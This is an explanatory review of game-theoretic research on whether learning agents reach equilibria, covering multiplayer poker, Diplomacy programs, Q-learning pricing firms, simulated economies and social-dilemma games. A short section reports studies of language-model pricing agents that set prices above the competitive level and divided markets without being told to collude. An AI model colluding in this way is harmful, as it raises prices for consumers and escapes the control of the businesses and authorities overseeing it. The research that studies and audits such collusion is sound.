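Researchers could attack Ataraxos, whose code is public, in the same way. If the attack took the same share of its target's training cost as the one on KataGo, it would cost about $1,100 at most, but that would pay only for an attack on the version without search. At 1.3 seconds per move, a typical game against the full program would take more than 13 minutes on one processor, so an exploiter that needed millions of games would cost far more to train.

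## What happens in games of three to seven players?

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium policies are safe against any opponent and interchangeable. Adding a third player removes both properties, even if the game is still zero-sum.

### Policies from different equilibria

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Suppose three players pick times on a clock face, and each scores the distance in hours to the nearest rival. If nobody randomises, they are at an equilibrium exactly when they are evenly spaced, for example at 12, 4 and 8, or at 1, 5 and 9.

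Suppose each player computes an equilibrium alone. Player 1 finds 12–4–8 and picks 12, player 2 finds 1–5–9 and picks 5, and player 3 finds 2–6–10 and picks 10. Players 1 and 3 are only two hours apart, so each scores 2 instead of 4. Player 1 could score 3.5 by moving to half past one, so the three choices are not an equilibrium, even though every player calculated correctly.

An equilibrium policy can also lose when the other players deviate together, as in the earlier game of heads or tails. *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) makes the same point with a similar coin game.

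### Three-player Kuhn poker

Three-player Kuhn poker adds a ten to the jack, queen and king, and once someone bets, the other two players must each call or fold. Each player can face four betting situations with each of four cards, so 48 probabilities describe all three players' policies.

Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a large family of equilibria by studying the results of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs with different random seeds, and then proved algebraically that they were equilibria. In all of them, player 1 begins by checking. Player 2 may bluff with the ten or the jack, each with probability up to 1/4. More bluffing moves money from player 1 to player 3 without changing player 2's own result. The table gives average winnings in chips per 96 hands.

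| Policies | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in which player 2 never bluffs | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Equilibrium in which player 2 bluffs as often as possible | −3 | −2 | +5 |
| Players 2 and 3 use policies from different equilibria | −2 | −3 | +5 |

Player 2 can therefore raise player 1's losses by half without reducing its own payoff. NashConv is zero at both equilibria, so it doesn't show which one the players have reached. A small side payment from player 3 would give player 2 a reason to bluff.

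In the last row, player 2's policy comes from an equilibrium in which player 3 bluffs with the ten, so player 2 sometimes calls a bet when holding the jack. But player 3's policy comes from an equilibrium in which it bluffs with the jack. When player 2 holds the jack, player 3 can't have it and must be betting with the king, so the call always loses. Szafron and colleagues show that player 2 can avoid this loss by bluffing equally often with the ten and the jack, if the others also choose policies from the family. The loss is only about a hundredth of a chip per hand, but mismatched equilibria can cause much larger losses in games that require cooperation.

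### How close self-play gets in small games

With three or more players, CFR guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Gibson (2013) proved in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that regret minimisation also eliminates strategies that always do worse than some alternative, including those that become inferior once other players have dropped their own inferior strategies. This is still much weaker than guaranteeing a Nash equilibrium.

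In games small enough for exact checks, CFR often does better than its guarantee. Abou Risk and Szafron ran it for 100 million iterations on three-player Kuhn poker, after which no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips per hand by deviating. In a three-player version of Leduc poker, however, one player could gain 0.13, and they concluded that CFR had not found an approximate equilibrium. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) reports much better results in the same game, where no player could gain more than 0.017 with CFR or 0.013 with CFR+, a faster variant.

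An algorithm that does well in one game doesn't reliably do well in similar ones. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), Ganzfried added a fifth card to three-player Kuhn poker. CFR improved quickly for several hundred iterations and then got significantly worse. Fictitious play also improved quickly, but oscillated. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020) found that fictitious play came closer to equilibrium than CFR in a variety of multiplayer games.

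At each step, Ganzfried's own method computes every player's best response, then shifts all the policies slightly in the direction that lowers NashConv, the players' total gain from deviating. After 20,000 steps, no player could gain more than 0.0016 by deviating. The method has no convergence guarantee, and independent learners could not use it because it needs the whole game tree and everyone's payoffs.

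Exact methods reach their limit at about the same size. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes an exact method that solves the four-card game in under 2.5 seconds. Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve the five-card game, even though each player has only 20 information sets.

Deep reinforcement learning has looked worse on this measure, judging by what exploiters won from Solly in three-player Liar's Poker.

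### Why poker may be a favourable case

MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for CFR's success in multiplayer poker. In some games, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games, one against each opponent. Write uᵢⱼ for what player i gets from its game with player j, and π̄ⱼ for player j's average policy during training. If the others play their average policies independently, a deviation π′ᵢ earns player i

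Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(π′ᵢ, π̄ⱼ).

Each term involves only one opponent, so correlation among the opponents does not affect the sum. If all the players' payoffs also add up to a constant, they cancel as they do in a two-player zero-sum game. So when n players reach a CCE with error ε, the NashConv of their average policies is at most nε.

Even in these games, an equilibrium policy isn't necessarily safe. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. Neither attacker gains by switching to attack player 0 on its own, because that would leave it open to the other. But if both switch, player 0 loses to both. An equilibrium policy is safe only if it is close to an equilibrium in each of the two-player games.

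Three-player Leduc poker does not split exactly into two-player games, but MacQueen and Wright could approximate it with a game that does. Among the policies that CFR+ learned, the approximation matched the original payoffs to within about 0.009, and the policies were within about 0.004 of equilibrium in each two-player part. As a result, a policy from one training run lost little when played against policies from other runs. The approximation was much worse for a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on conventions.

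MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer Texas hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits up this way. Data from Abou Risk and Szafron make this plausible. When three copies of the same program played hold'em, one of them folded before the first shared cards were dealt in 52% to 70% of hands, depending on the program, so much of the game had only two players.

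### Pluribus

Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em is far too large to check exactly how close a strategy is to equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, first learned a rough strategy for the whole game through self-play, using a form of CFR that samples actions. To make this feasible, it grouped similar hands and considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144.

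After the first round of betting, Pluribus improves on this plan by searching ahead. Like DeepStack, it works out a policy for every hand it could be holding. At the end of the lookahead, each player in the search can choose among four ways to continue: the original plan, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. If Pluribus considered a predictable policy, its simulated opponents could exploit it by switching to a different continuation.

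Brown and Sandholm tested the program in two ways:

- **One Pluribus and five professionals.** Thirteen players, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns at the table for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They shared $50,000 according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so opponents could study its habits. Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025.
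- **One professional and five copies of Pluribus.** Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands. Pluribus won 0.032 big blinds per hand from them on average, with a standard error of 0.015.

Both figures include a statistical correction for luck. They are 1.9 and 2.1 standard errors above zero, enough to pass the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

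The test with five copies is also a weak check for equilibrium, because five players keep their policies fixed while the sixth looks for a better one. Neither professional found a profitable deviation. However, Brown and Sandholm did not release Pluribus's code, so outsiders can't train an agent to exploit the original program.

"Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker" doesn't claim that Pluribus plays a Nash equilibrium. It argues that "our goal should not be a specific game-theoretic solution concept" but a program that consistently beats people.

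### Diplomacy

Unlike poker players, who seldom need one another's help, Diplomacy players can hardly win without it. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. In a draw, each player's share of the points is proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The seven scores add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

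In the no-press version, players can communicate only through their moves. They submit their orders at the same time, but everyone sees the board. The results below are therefore evidence more about having many players than about private information.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without any human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA uses a neural network to propose a short list. It then estimates the value of the resulting positions with another network and uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium for the current turn. During training, it also tries small changes to its best orders and adds any improvements to the list. Both networks learn from these equilibria.

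In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA was superhuman but far from equilibrium, like KataGo. It averaged 78% in 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck, but an agent trained to exploit it won about 86% of games, even when DORA also searched for extra orders during play.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. One of these programs, the earlier SearchBot, learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. Another, HumanDNVI-NPU, started from networks trained on human games and then improved its estimates of positions through self-play.

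| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, original run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, original run | 3.2% |

In every pairing, whichever program played alone against copies of the other scored below average. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side does badly only if the other does well. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seeds were incompatible.

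The rules of Diplomacy may explain this. Two units combine their strength when one attacks and the other supports it, and their orders must match exactly. Allies therefore need shared conventions about who attacks, who supports and where. Many conventions work equally well if everyone follows the same one, but a player who follows a different one gives support that nobody uses.

One would expect these scores if each run had settled near a different equilibrium, because a lone deviator does badly in each population. But each match tests only one deviation, so the scores don't show how close any run came to equilibrium.

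### Anchoring self-play to human games

Starting from networks trained on human games helps a program to play with people, but ordinary self-play gradually moves it away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this with a penalty. If τᵢ is a policy trained to imitate people, each player maximises

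Vᵢ(π) − λ KL(πᵢ, τᵢ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. This resembles the penalties that stop cycling in two-player games, but here human play serves as the reference policy. If Q(a) is the expected score from order a, the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B would raise the expected score by 5 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the program still chooses A 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses A only 6% of the time. A strong penalty keeps the program close to human habits unless departing from them would raise its expected score a lot.

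The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of λ values, some that keep their play close to human play and some that put more weight on winning. It then chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it plays to win while predicting that the others will behave roughly like people.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA, BRBot and two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. BRBot had learned an approximate best response to the imitation policy. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Organisers paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion.

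| Player | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger human anchor | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus, weaker human anchor | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 players with at least five games, and the margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are too wide to show conclusively that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The results do show a clear gap between Diplodocus and DORA. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

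### Is Nash equilibrium the wrong target?

Some researchers conclude from results like these that a program should aim to do well against the players it will meet. In its announcement of Pluribus, Facebook AI pointed out that a player can lose even with an exact Nash equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) found that in three-player Kuhn poker, a program that learned its opponents' habits did significantly better than exact equilibrium strategies.

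The Diplomacy tournament also supports this view. Participants of average strength would score about 14%, while BRBot scored 23%, so a typical participant could probably have gained several percentage points by playing like BRBot. The human population was evidently not close to an equilibrium, and a program that assumed it was would have missed a chance to score higher.

With this target, however, a good score applies only to the population of players it was measured against. The people who played Diplodocus in 2022 might play differently after a hundred more games against it. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a target that depends less on the opponents: in a symmetric game with n players and a fixed total payoff, each player should secure at least 1/n of the total. Even this is sometimes impossible for a fixed policy. In the game of heads or tails, two opponents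 who know a player's policy can both choose the side it plays less often, or either side if it mixes evenly. The player then loses at least half the time, so it has to adapt to secure an equal share.

One argument for keeping equilibrium as the target is that, when everyone can retrain, any other set of policies gives at least one player a reason to change and so is unlikely to last. On this view, DORA's poor results among people don't count against equilibrium itself, because DORA may have learned a different equilibrium from the one closest to human habits. Researchers lack a theory of equilibrium selection. Szafron and colleagues' advice to player 2 in Kuhn poker is a small example, since it selects the equilibrium policies with the best worst-case result against the rest of the equilibrium family. The human anchor in Diplodocus can also serve as a selection rule, because it favours conventions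 that people already use.

But a selection theory based only on payoffs can't supply such conventions. In the Lemonade Stand Game, the evenly spaced equilibria differ only by a rotation of the ring, so the payoffs don't favour one over another. A payoff-based rule could single out only the equilibrium in which everybody picks a point at random, where each player scores 2 on average instead of 4. To do better, the players need something from outside the game, such as a shared landmark or a record of how others have played.

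## Do simulated markets, economies and societies of learning agents settle near an equilibrium?

Firms that compete repeatedly can usually see their rivals' past prices. Prices well above the competitive level can then be an equilibrium, provided each firm expects that cutting its price would start a price war that would cost it more than it gained from the cut. Competition authorities worry that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high in this way by trial and error, because cartel law mostly targets explicit agreements. Simple pricing games are small enough for researchers to calculate exact best responses, which they cannot do in simulated economies and societies.

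### Two firms that learn to set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously, period after period. A firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁, since each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.473 and each would earn 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.338 on each.

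Each firm runs Q-learning on its own profits and starts with no knowledge of demand. It has 15 possible prices and remembers only what both firms charged in the previous period, so it can face 225 situations. Both firms choose prices at random at first, and after t periods each still does so with probability e^(−βt). In the main experiment β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so this probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends when neither firm's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

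The profit index compares the firms' average profit π̄ with the competitive profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

The index averaged 0.85 across 1,000 training runs, so each firm earned about 44% more than under competition. With the same learning settings, the index was 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four.

The index depended on how much the firms valued the future, which suggests that their high profits did not simply come from failing to notice that a lower price would be more profitable. In the main experiment, the discount factor δ, the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's, was 0.95. At δ = 0.35 the index fell to 0.16, and most of what remained came from the spacing of the available prices. Firms that had failed to learn would have little reason to behave so differently when δ changed.

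### A forced price cut

As a more direct test, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning, forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, and then let both firms follow their trained policies. The rival responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the deviating firm's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average.

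Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms and found the same pattern. But in 960 of the pairs, the rival also cut its price when they forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 914 pairs, the firms returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible situations. Because the fall and recovery follow almost any disturbance, they are weak evidence that the firms have learned to punish cheating in particular.

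Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both firms cut their prices further before recovering, which they argue would not happen in a system that mechanically returns to rest. But this evidence is inconclusive, because a lookup table can move prices in any direction as they return. In any case, an equilibrium requires only that the rival's response make every deviation unprofitable, whatever else triggers that response.

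### Are the trained firms at an equilibrium?

A trained rival reacts only to the previous period's prices, so a firm playing against it faces an MDP with 225 states and would not benefit from a longer memory. A computer can solve this MDP exactly in an instant.

Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their runs, both firms played best responses at the prices they actually charged. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. The firms very rarely played best responses in all 225 situations, as subgame perfection requires, and the average loss across all situations was 1.8%.

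The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had a very different result. An exact best response raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both firms played best responses in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Their training, unlike the original, ran for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%.

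They think the two studies measured different things. In their reading, the original procedure has a firm change its price once and then return to its trained policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no deviation of any length is profitable. Checking single changes is enough only if it is done in every situation, because a longer deviation can start with a loss and then exploit the rival's poor responses to unfamiliar prices.

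Small mistakes in those situations can add up to a large gain. Write g(s) for what a firm gains in situation s by changing its price once and then returning to its trained policy. If a plan leads through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and g refers to the price it chooses in each, its total gain is

g(s₀) + δg(s₁) + δ²g(s₂) + …

With δ = 0.95 the weights sum to 20, so an average gain of only half a percent per period adds up to about 10%. The original study found an average loss of 1.8% across all situations, so its figures are compatible with the audit's. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have read the procedure correctly, the firms reached a Nash equilibrium less often than "about half" suggests.

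The firms don't find the profitable plans because their exploration fades before they have seen most situations more than a few times. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, since the firms no longer try the prices they are mistaken about.

The firms' learned behavior also suits only the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained firms with new rivals, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. With further learning, it recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. In the audit, which kept the policies fixed, a similar index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

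### A version with two prices

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the game to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, so that they could list every equilibrium. The table shows a firm's profit in one period.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges the high price | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges the low price | 0.368 | 0.223 |

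This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is an equilibrium for both firms to always charge the low price, however patient they are. In another equilibrium, called win-stay, lose-shift, each firm charges the high price if both charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. A firm that undercuts gains 0.030 immediately but loses 0.115 in the next period, when both charge the low price. Both then return to the high price, so undercutting is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.27. In a third equilibrium, a single price cut ends cooperation permanently.

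With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, 41% of 1,000 training runs ended with both firms using win-stay, lose-shift, 3.6% with both always charging the low price, and 2.4% with both using the unforgiving rule. den Boer and colleagues counted a pair of strategies as an equilibrium only if each was a best response to the other after every combination of past prices. About 53% of runs ended with pairs that failed this test, though some of those pairs may still have been at a Nash equilibrium on the path of play.

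Their analysis also explains why learning takes so long. While the rival chooses many prices at random, cooperation isn't worthwhile. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the probability of a random price drops below 29%. Even then, both firms have to try the high price together several times before they learn its value, and they do so less often as exploration fades. When exploration faded ten times as fast, the share of runs that reached one of the two cooperative equilibria fell from 46% to 16%.

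### Training time, exploration and missed profits

In the original experiment, training took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. At one price change an hour, a million periods would last 114 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before training ends and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. The second point is weaker, because programs trained separately would not have learned to respond to each other. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) offers a stronger reply, since its more advanced learners reached collusive prices much faster, and in a subset of runs their policies were best responses to each other.

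Another objection is that prices can depend on what a firm learns from each period. With ordinary Q-learning, a firm updates its estimate only for the price it charged. With synchronous updates, it also works out what every other price would have earned and updates those estimates too. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that synchronous updates can lead to competitive prices, while ordinary updates can lead to prices close to the monopoly level. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, states this result for firms that give no weight to future profits.

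The two-price game shows why the updates matter for such firms. If both charge the high price, a synchronous learner sees that the low price would have earned 0.368 instead of 0.338, and switches. An ordinary learner may have tried the low price only when its rival was also charging it, and so may still value it at 0.223. High prices are never an equilibrium for firms that care only about the present, so in this case they reflect a failure to learn. Firms with δ = 0.95 can charge high prices at an equilibrium, so the experiment with impatient firms doesn't show that high prices are a mistake for these more patient firms.

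In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to exploration. Asker and colleagues' ordinary learners tried prices mechanically, whereas Calvano and colleagues' learners tried them at random, which they argue leads to genuine collusion. But research reviewed in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds that too much exploration prevents collusion. Constant exploration keeps disrupting cooperation and gives each firm more chances to discover a profitable deviation.

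### When firms cannot see what their rivals did

In the pricing game, both firms see all past prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also studied a game with hidden information in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), adapting a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter. Two firms choose production quantities q₁ and q₂, and the market price is d − q₁ − q₂. The demand level d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. The firms see only the previous price, not d.

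The two firms would produce 100 units each under competition and 75 each under perfect collusion. Suppose a firm that produces 75 sees a price of 140. It can't tell whether its rival also produced 75 in a period of low demand or cheated by producing 95 in a period of high demand. A firm that never punished low prices would encourage its rival to cheat, so a collusive equilibrium must include some price wars that start even though nobody cheated.

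The trained firms did respond this way, producing more after a low price and cutting back gradually as the price recovered. Hiding the rival's output reduced collusion only moderately. The profit index was 0.76, compared with 0.80 when the firms could see each other's output and 0.84 when demand was also constant. With five demand levels between 250 and 350, it was 0.72.

These figures measure profits, and the study doesn't report how often the policies were best responses. An exact check would be easy in the version with two demand levels. Since the rival reacts only to the last price and demand is independent from period to period, the deviating firm would face an MDP with just 37 states, one for each possible price.

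### Language models as price setters

Researchers have also had large language models set prices. Sara Fish and colleagues found that these agents can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their study as the first to claim to have tested this experimentally. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with a lasting memory divided several markets among themselves without communicating.

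These agents typically read the history of the market as text and reason about their next move, while the network's weights stay fixed. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about how trained models play, not about whether reinforcement learning within a market converges. High prices alone also don't show that the agents are near an equilibrium. Showing that would require checking how close each agent's strategy is to a best response to the others.

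*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more reason to undercut. The same is true in the two-price game. Against a rival that plays win-stay, lose-shift, a firm with δ = 0.95 loses about 0.08 by undercutting once, while a firm with δ = 0.2 gains about 0.01. Most experiments with Q-learning use identical firms, which probably makes collusion look easier than it would be in a real market.

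### An economy with 111 agents

In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained 100 consumers, ten firms and a government together. Each time step represents three months. Consumers decide how much to work, for which firm, and what to buy. Firms set prices and wages, and the government sets tax rates and divides the revenue equally among the consumers. Unlike many economic models, this one doesn't force supply to equal demand, so buyers get less than they asked for when a good runs short.

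Every agent sees prices, wages, stocks of goods and tax rates. A consumer also sees its own savings and dislike of work, and a firm sees its own funds, capital and technology. The government has no private information. All agents of one type share a neural network, which receives each agent's individual characteristics as inputs and so can treat them differently.

When all the agents learned from scratch at once, the economy often shut down. Firms that are still experimenting may charge prices nobody can afford or pay no wages. Consumers then have no reason to work, and firms with no workers and no customers can't learn which prices would be profitable. Curry and colleagues avoided this by training in stages:

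1. Consumers learn while prices, wages and taxes stay fixed. Their dislike of work starts low and rises gradually.
2. Prices and wages begin to vary at random over a widening range, and consumers learn to respond to them.
3. Firms start learning too.
4. Tax rates vary over a widening range while consumers and firms adapt.
5. The government starts learning.

Each type also starts with a large entropy bonus that later shrinks, so that no type exploits the others before they have had time to respond.

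To check the result, Curry and colleagues held two types of agent fixed and continued to train the third. They measured how much the third type's reward rose, as a percentage of its rise during the original training. Over ten runs, this gain was always below 3% for consumers, 10% for firms and 1% for the government, and apart from a few anomalies it was below 0.2%, 5% and 0.1% respectively. The gains had been much larger halfway through the original training, so by this measure the agents had moved towards an equilibrium.

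### What a check by type can miss

As with any trained exploiter, these gains are lower bounds on the largest possible gains. The check also treats the economy as a game with three players, so all 100 consumers or all ten firms change their policy together, whereas a Nash equilibrium among the individual agents requires that no single agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

Suppose two firms in the two-price game both charge the high price and meet only once. If both switch to the low price, each firm's profit falls from 0.338 to 0.223, so a check by type shows no gain from switching. But a firm that switches alone earns 0.368. A cartel could therefore pass the check even though every member would profit by cheating alone. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that a best response for a whole type need not be one for an individual. They also observed that consumers' average utility sometimes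 fell during their own extra training, as more of them competed for scarce goods. In such cases the average is a poor guide to what one consumer could gain by deviating alone.

Training a separate exploiter for each of the ten firms would be a better test and would not take an unusual amount of compute. The exploiters should have memory, because the trained networks respond only to current information and a firm might profit from tracking its rivals' behavior over time.

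Training runs reached several different outcomes. In an economy without foreign trade, most runs ended with very low wages and little work or production, but one had much higher output and welfare. When firms could also export, outcomes varied more. Some firms set high prices and sold mainly abroad, while others lowered their prices and sold to consumers. The government's measure of social welfare ranged from about 3,000 to 4,000, compared with 3,160 under the best fixed tax rate. An economist who ran the simulation only once could therefore misjudge a policy's effects.

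The stagnant economies might be equilibria. If nobody works or buys anything, one consumer can't revive the economy alone. A firm might revive it by offering a good wage, but only if consumers responded, and consumers who have rarely seen good wages may not have learned to respond. The equilibrium would then depend on untrained behaviour, as it does with the empty threat in the entry game.

### The AI Economist

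The staged training grew out of an earlier project, the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2020 and published in *Science Advances* in 2022. In its main simulations, four or ten workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each worker sees only the nearby part of the map. A planner, which can't observe their skills, learns to set income taxes while the workers learn to respond.

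In a simplified economy with only one time step, the planner recovered the tax schedule that is optimal in economic theory. This is a useful check of the method, but no such schedule is known for the larger simulations. The main result there is that the learned taxes produced higher social welfare than the other tax systems tested, which doesn't show whether any worker could have earned more by behaving differently. If the workers were far from their best responses, the same taxes might perform worse once the workers had learned more.

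### Apples and unfamiliar partners

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, games in which cooperating or defecting is a pattern of behaviour over many steps rather than a single choice. In one, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Each agent sees only the area around it and learns independently with deep Q-learning. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired more often when apples were scarce.

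In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack but fired more in Gathering. Hunting together and aiming a beam are both harder to learn than acting alone, so some agents may be less aggressive because they are less skilled.

Larger groups can find restraint harder to learn. In a related game that Julien Pérolat and colleagues published in 2017, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but twelve agents learning together at first picked the apples until none were left. Later they learned to remove one another with the beam, and the apples lasted longer because fewer agents were harvesting at once.

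Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, places trained agents among unfamiliar agents from separate training runs. Its more than 80 scenarios involve problems such as sharing resources and returning favours. The tests revealed weaknesses that the agents' training scores had hidden. Like the rematched pricing programs, agents can do well with familiar partners and badly with strangers. They may still have been near an equilibrium in their original group, since policies from different equilibria often work poorly together.

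### Is mutual defection an equilibrium?

When a group of learners ends up fighting or overharvesting, each agent may be making the best of what the others do, training may have missed a better outcome, or both. In the two-price game, a firm whose rival always charges the low price earns 0.223 by matching it and would earn 0.118 by charging the high price, so no exploiter could do better. But with δ = 0.95, win-stay, lose-shift is also an equilibrium, and under it both firms earn 0.338.

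A best-response check on the defectors therefore can't show on its own whether the incentives make cooperation impossible. If no exploiter gains against the defectors, researchers should also build a cooperative set of policies, by hand if necessary, and apply the same check. If no exploiter gains against that set either, the incentives allow cooperation, and the failure to cooperate is a problem of exploration or equilibrium selection.

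Leibo and colleagues did part of this. They sorted trained policies into more cooperative and more aggressive ones, played them against each other, and recorded the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. Many of the tables were prisoner's dilemmas, in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But the tables did not include policies that reward cooperation and punish defection. The agents could hardly have learned such policies, because their networks took only the current view as input and could not remember what the other agent had done.

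Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand to test what their pricing agents could have learned. The rules fit into the same table of 225 situations that the agents used, so limited memory does not explain why the agents hadn't learned them. In a second test, each trained agent played against a rival that cooperates until the first price cut and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut this rival, which ended their chance of lasting cooperation.

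### The checks compared

The table lists what each study measured. The gains are not directly comparable, because the studies express them as shares of different quantities.

| Study | Agents | What each observes | Method | Check | Gap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, pricing | 2 firms in the main experiment | Both firms' last prices | Independent Q-learning | Best response at the prices actually charged | Average loss 0.2%; none in about half of runs |
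| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 2 firms | Both firms' last prices | Independent Q-learning | Exact best response | Average gain 17.5%, or 10.4% with the original stopping rule |
| den Boer and colleagues | 2 firms | Both firms' last prices | Independent Q-learning with two prices | Comparison with a full list of equilibria | About 53% of runs at no equilibrium |
| Calvano and colleagues, hidden output | 2 firms | Last market price | Independent Q-learning | Forced increase in output | Best-response gain not reported |
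| Curry and colleagues | 100 consumers, 10 firms, 1 government | Public data and own circumstances | Policy gradients in stages, one network per type | Extra training of one type at a time | Below 3%, 10% and 1% of the earlier improvement |
| AI Economist | 4 or 10 workers, 1 planner | Workers see the nearby map; the planner cannot see skills | Deep reinforcement learning at two levels | Known optimal tax in a one-step economy; welfare comparisons | The welfare comparisons give none |
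| Gathering and Wolfpack | 2 | Nearby part of the map | Independent deep Q-learning | Payoff table of trained policies | Covers only switches between those policies |
| Melting Pot | Varies by game | Nearby part of the map | Several deep learning methods | Scores with unfamiliar partners | The scores give none |
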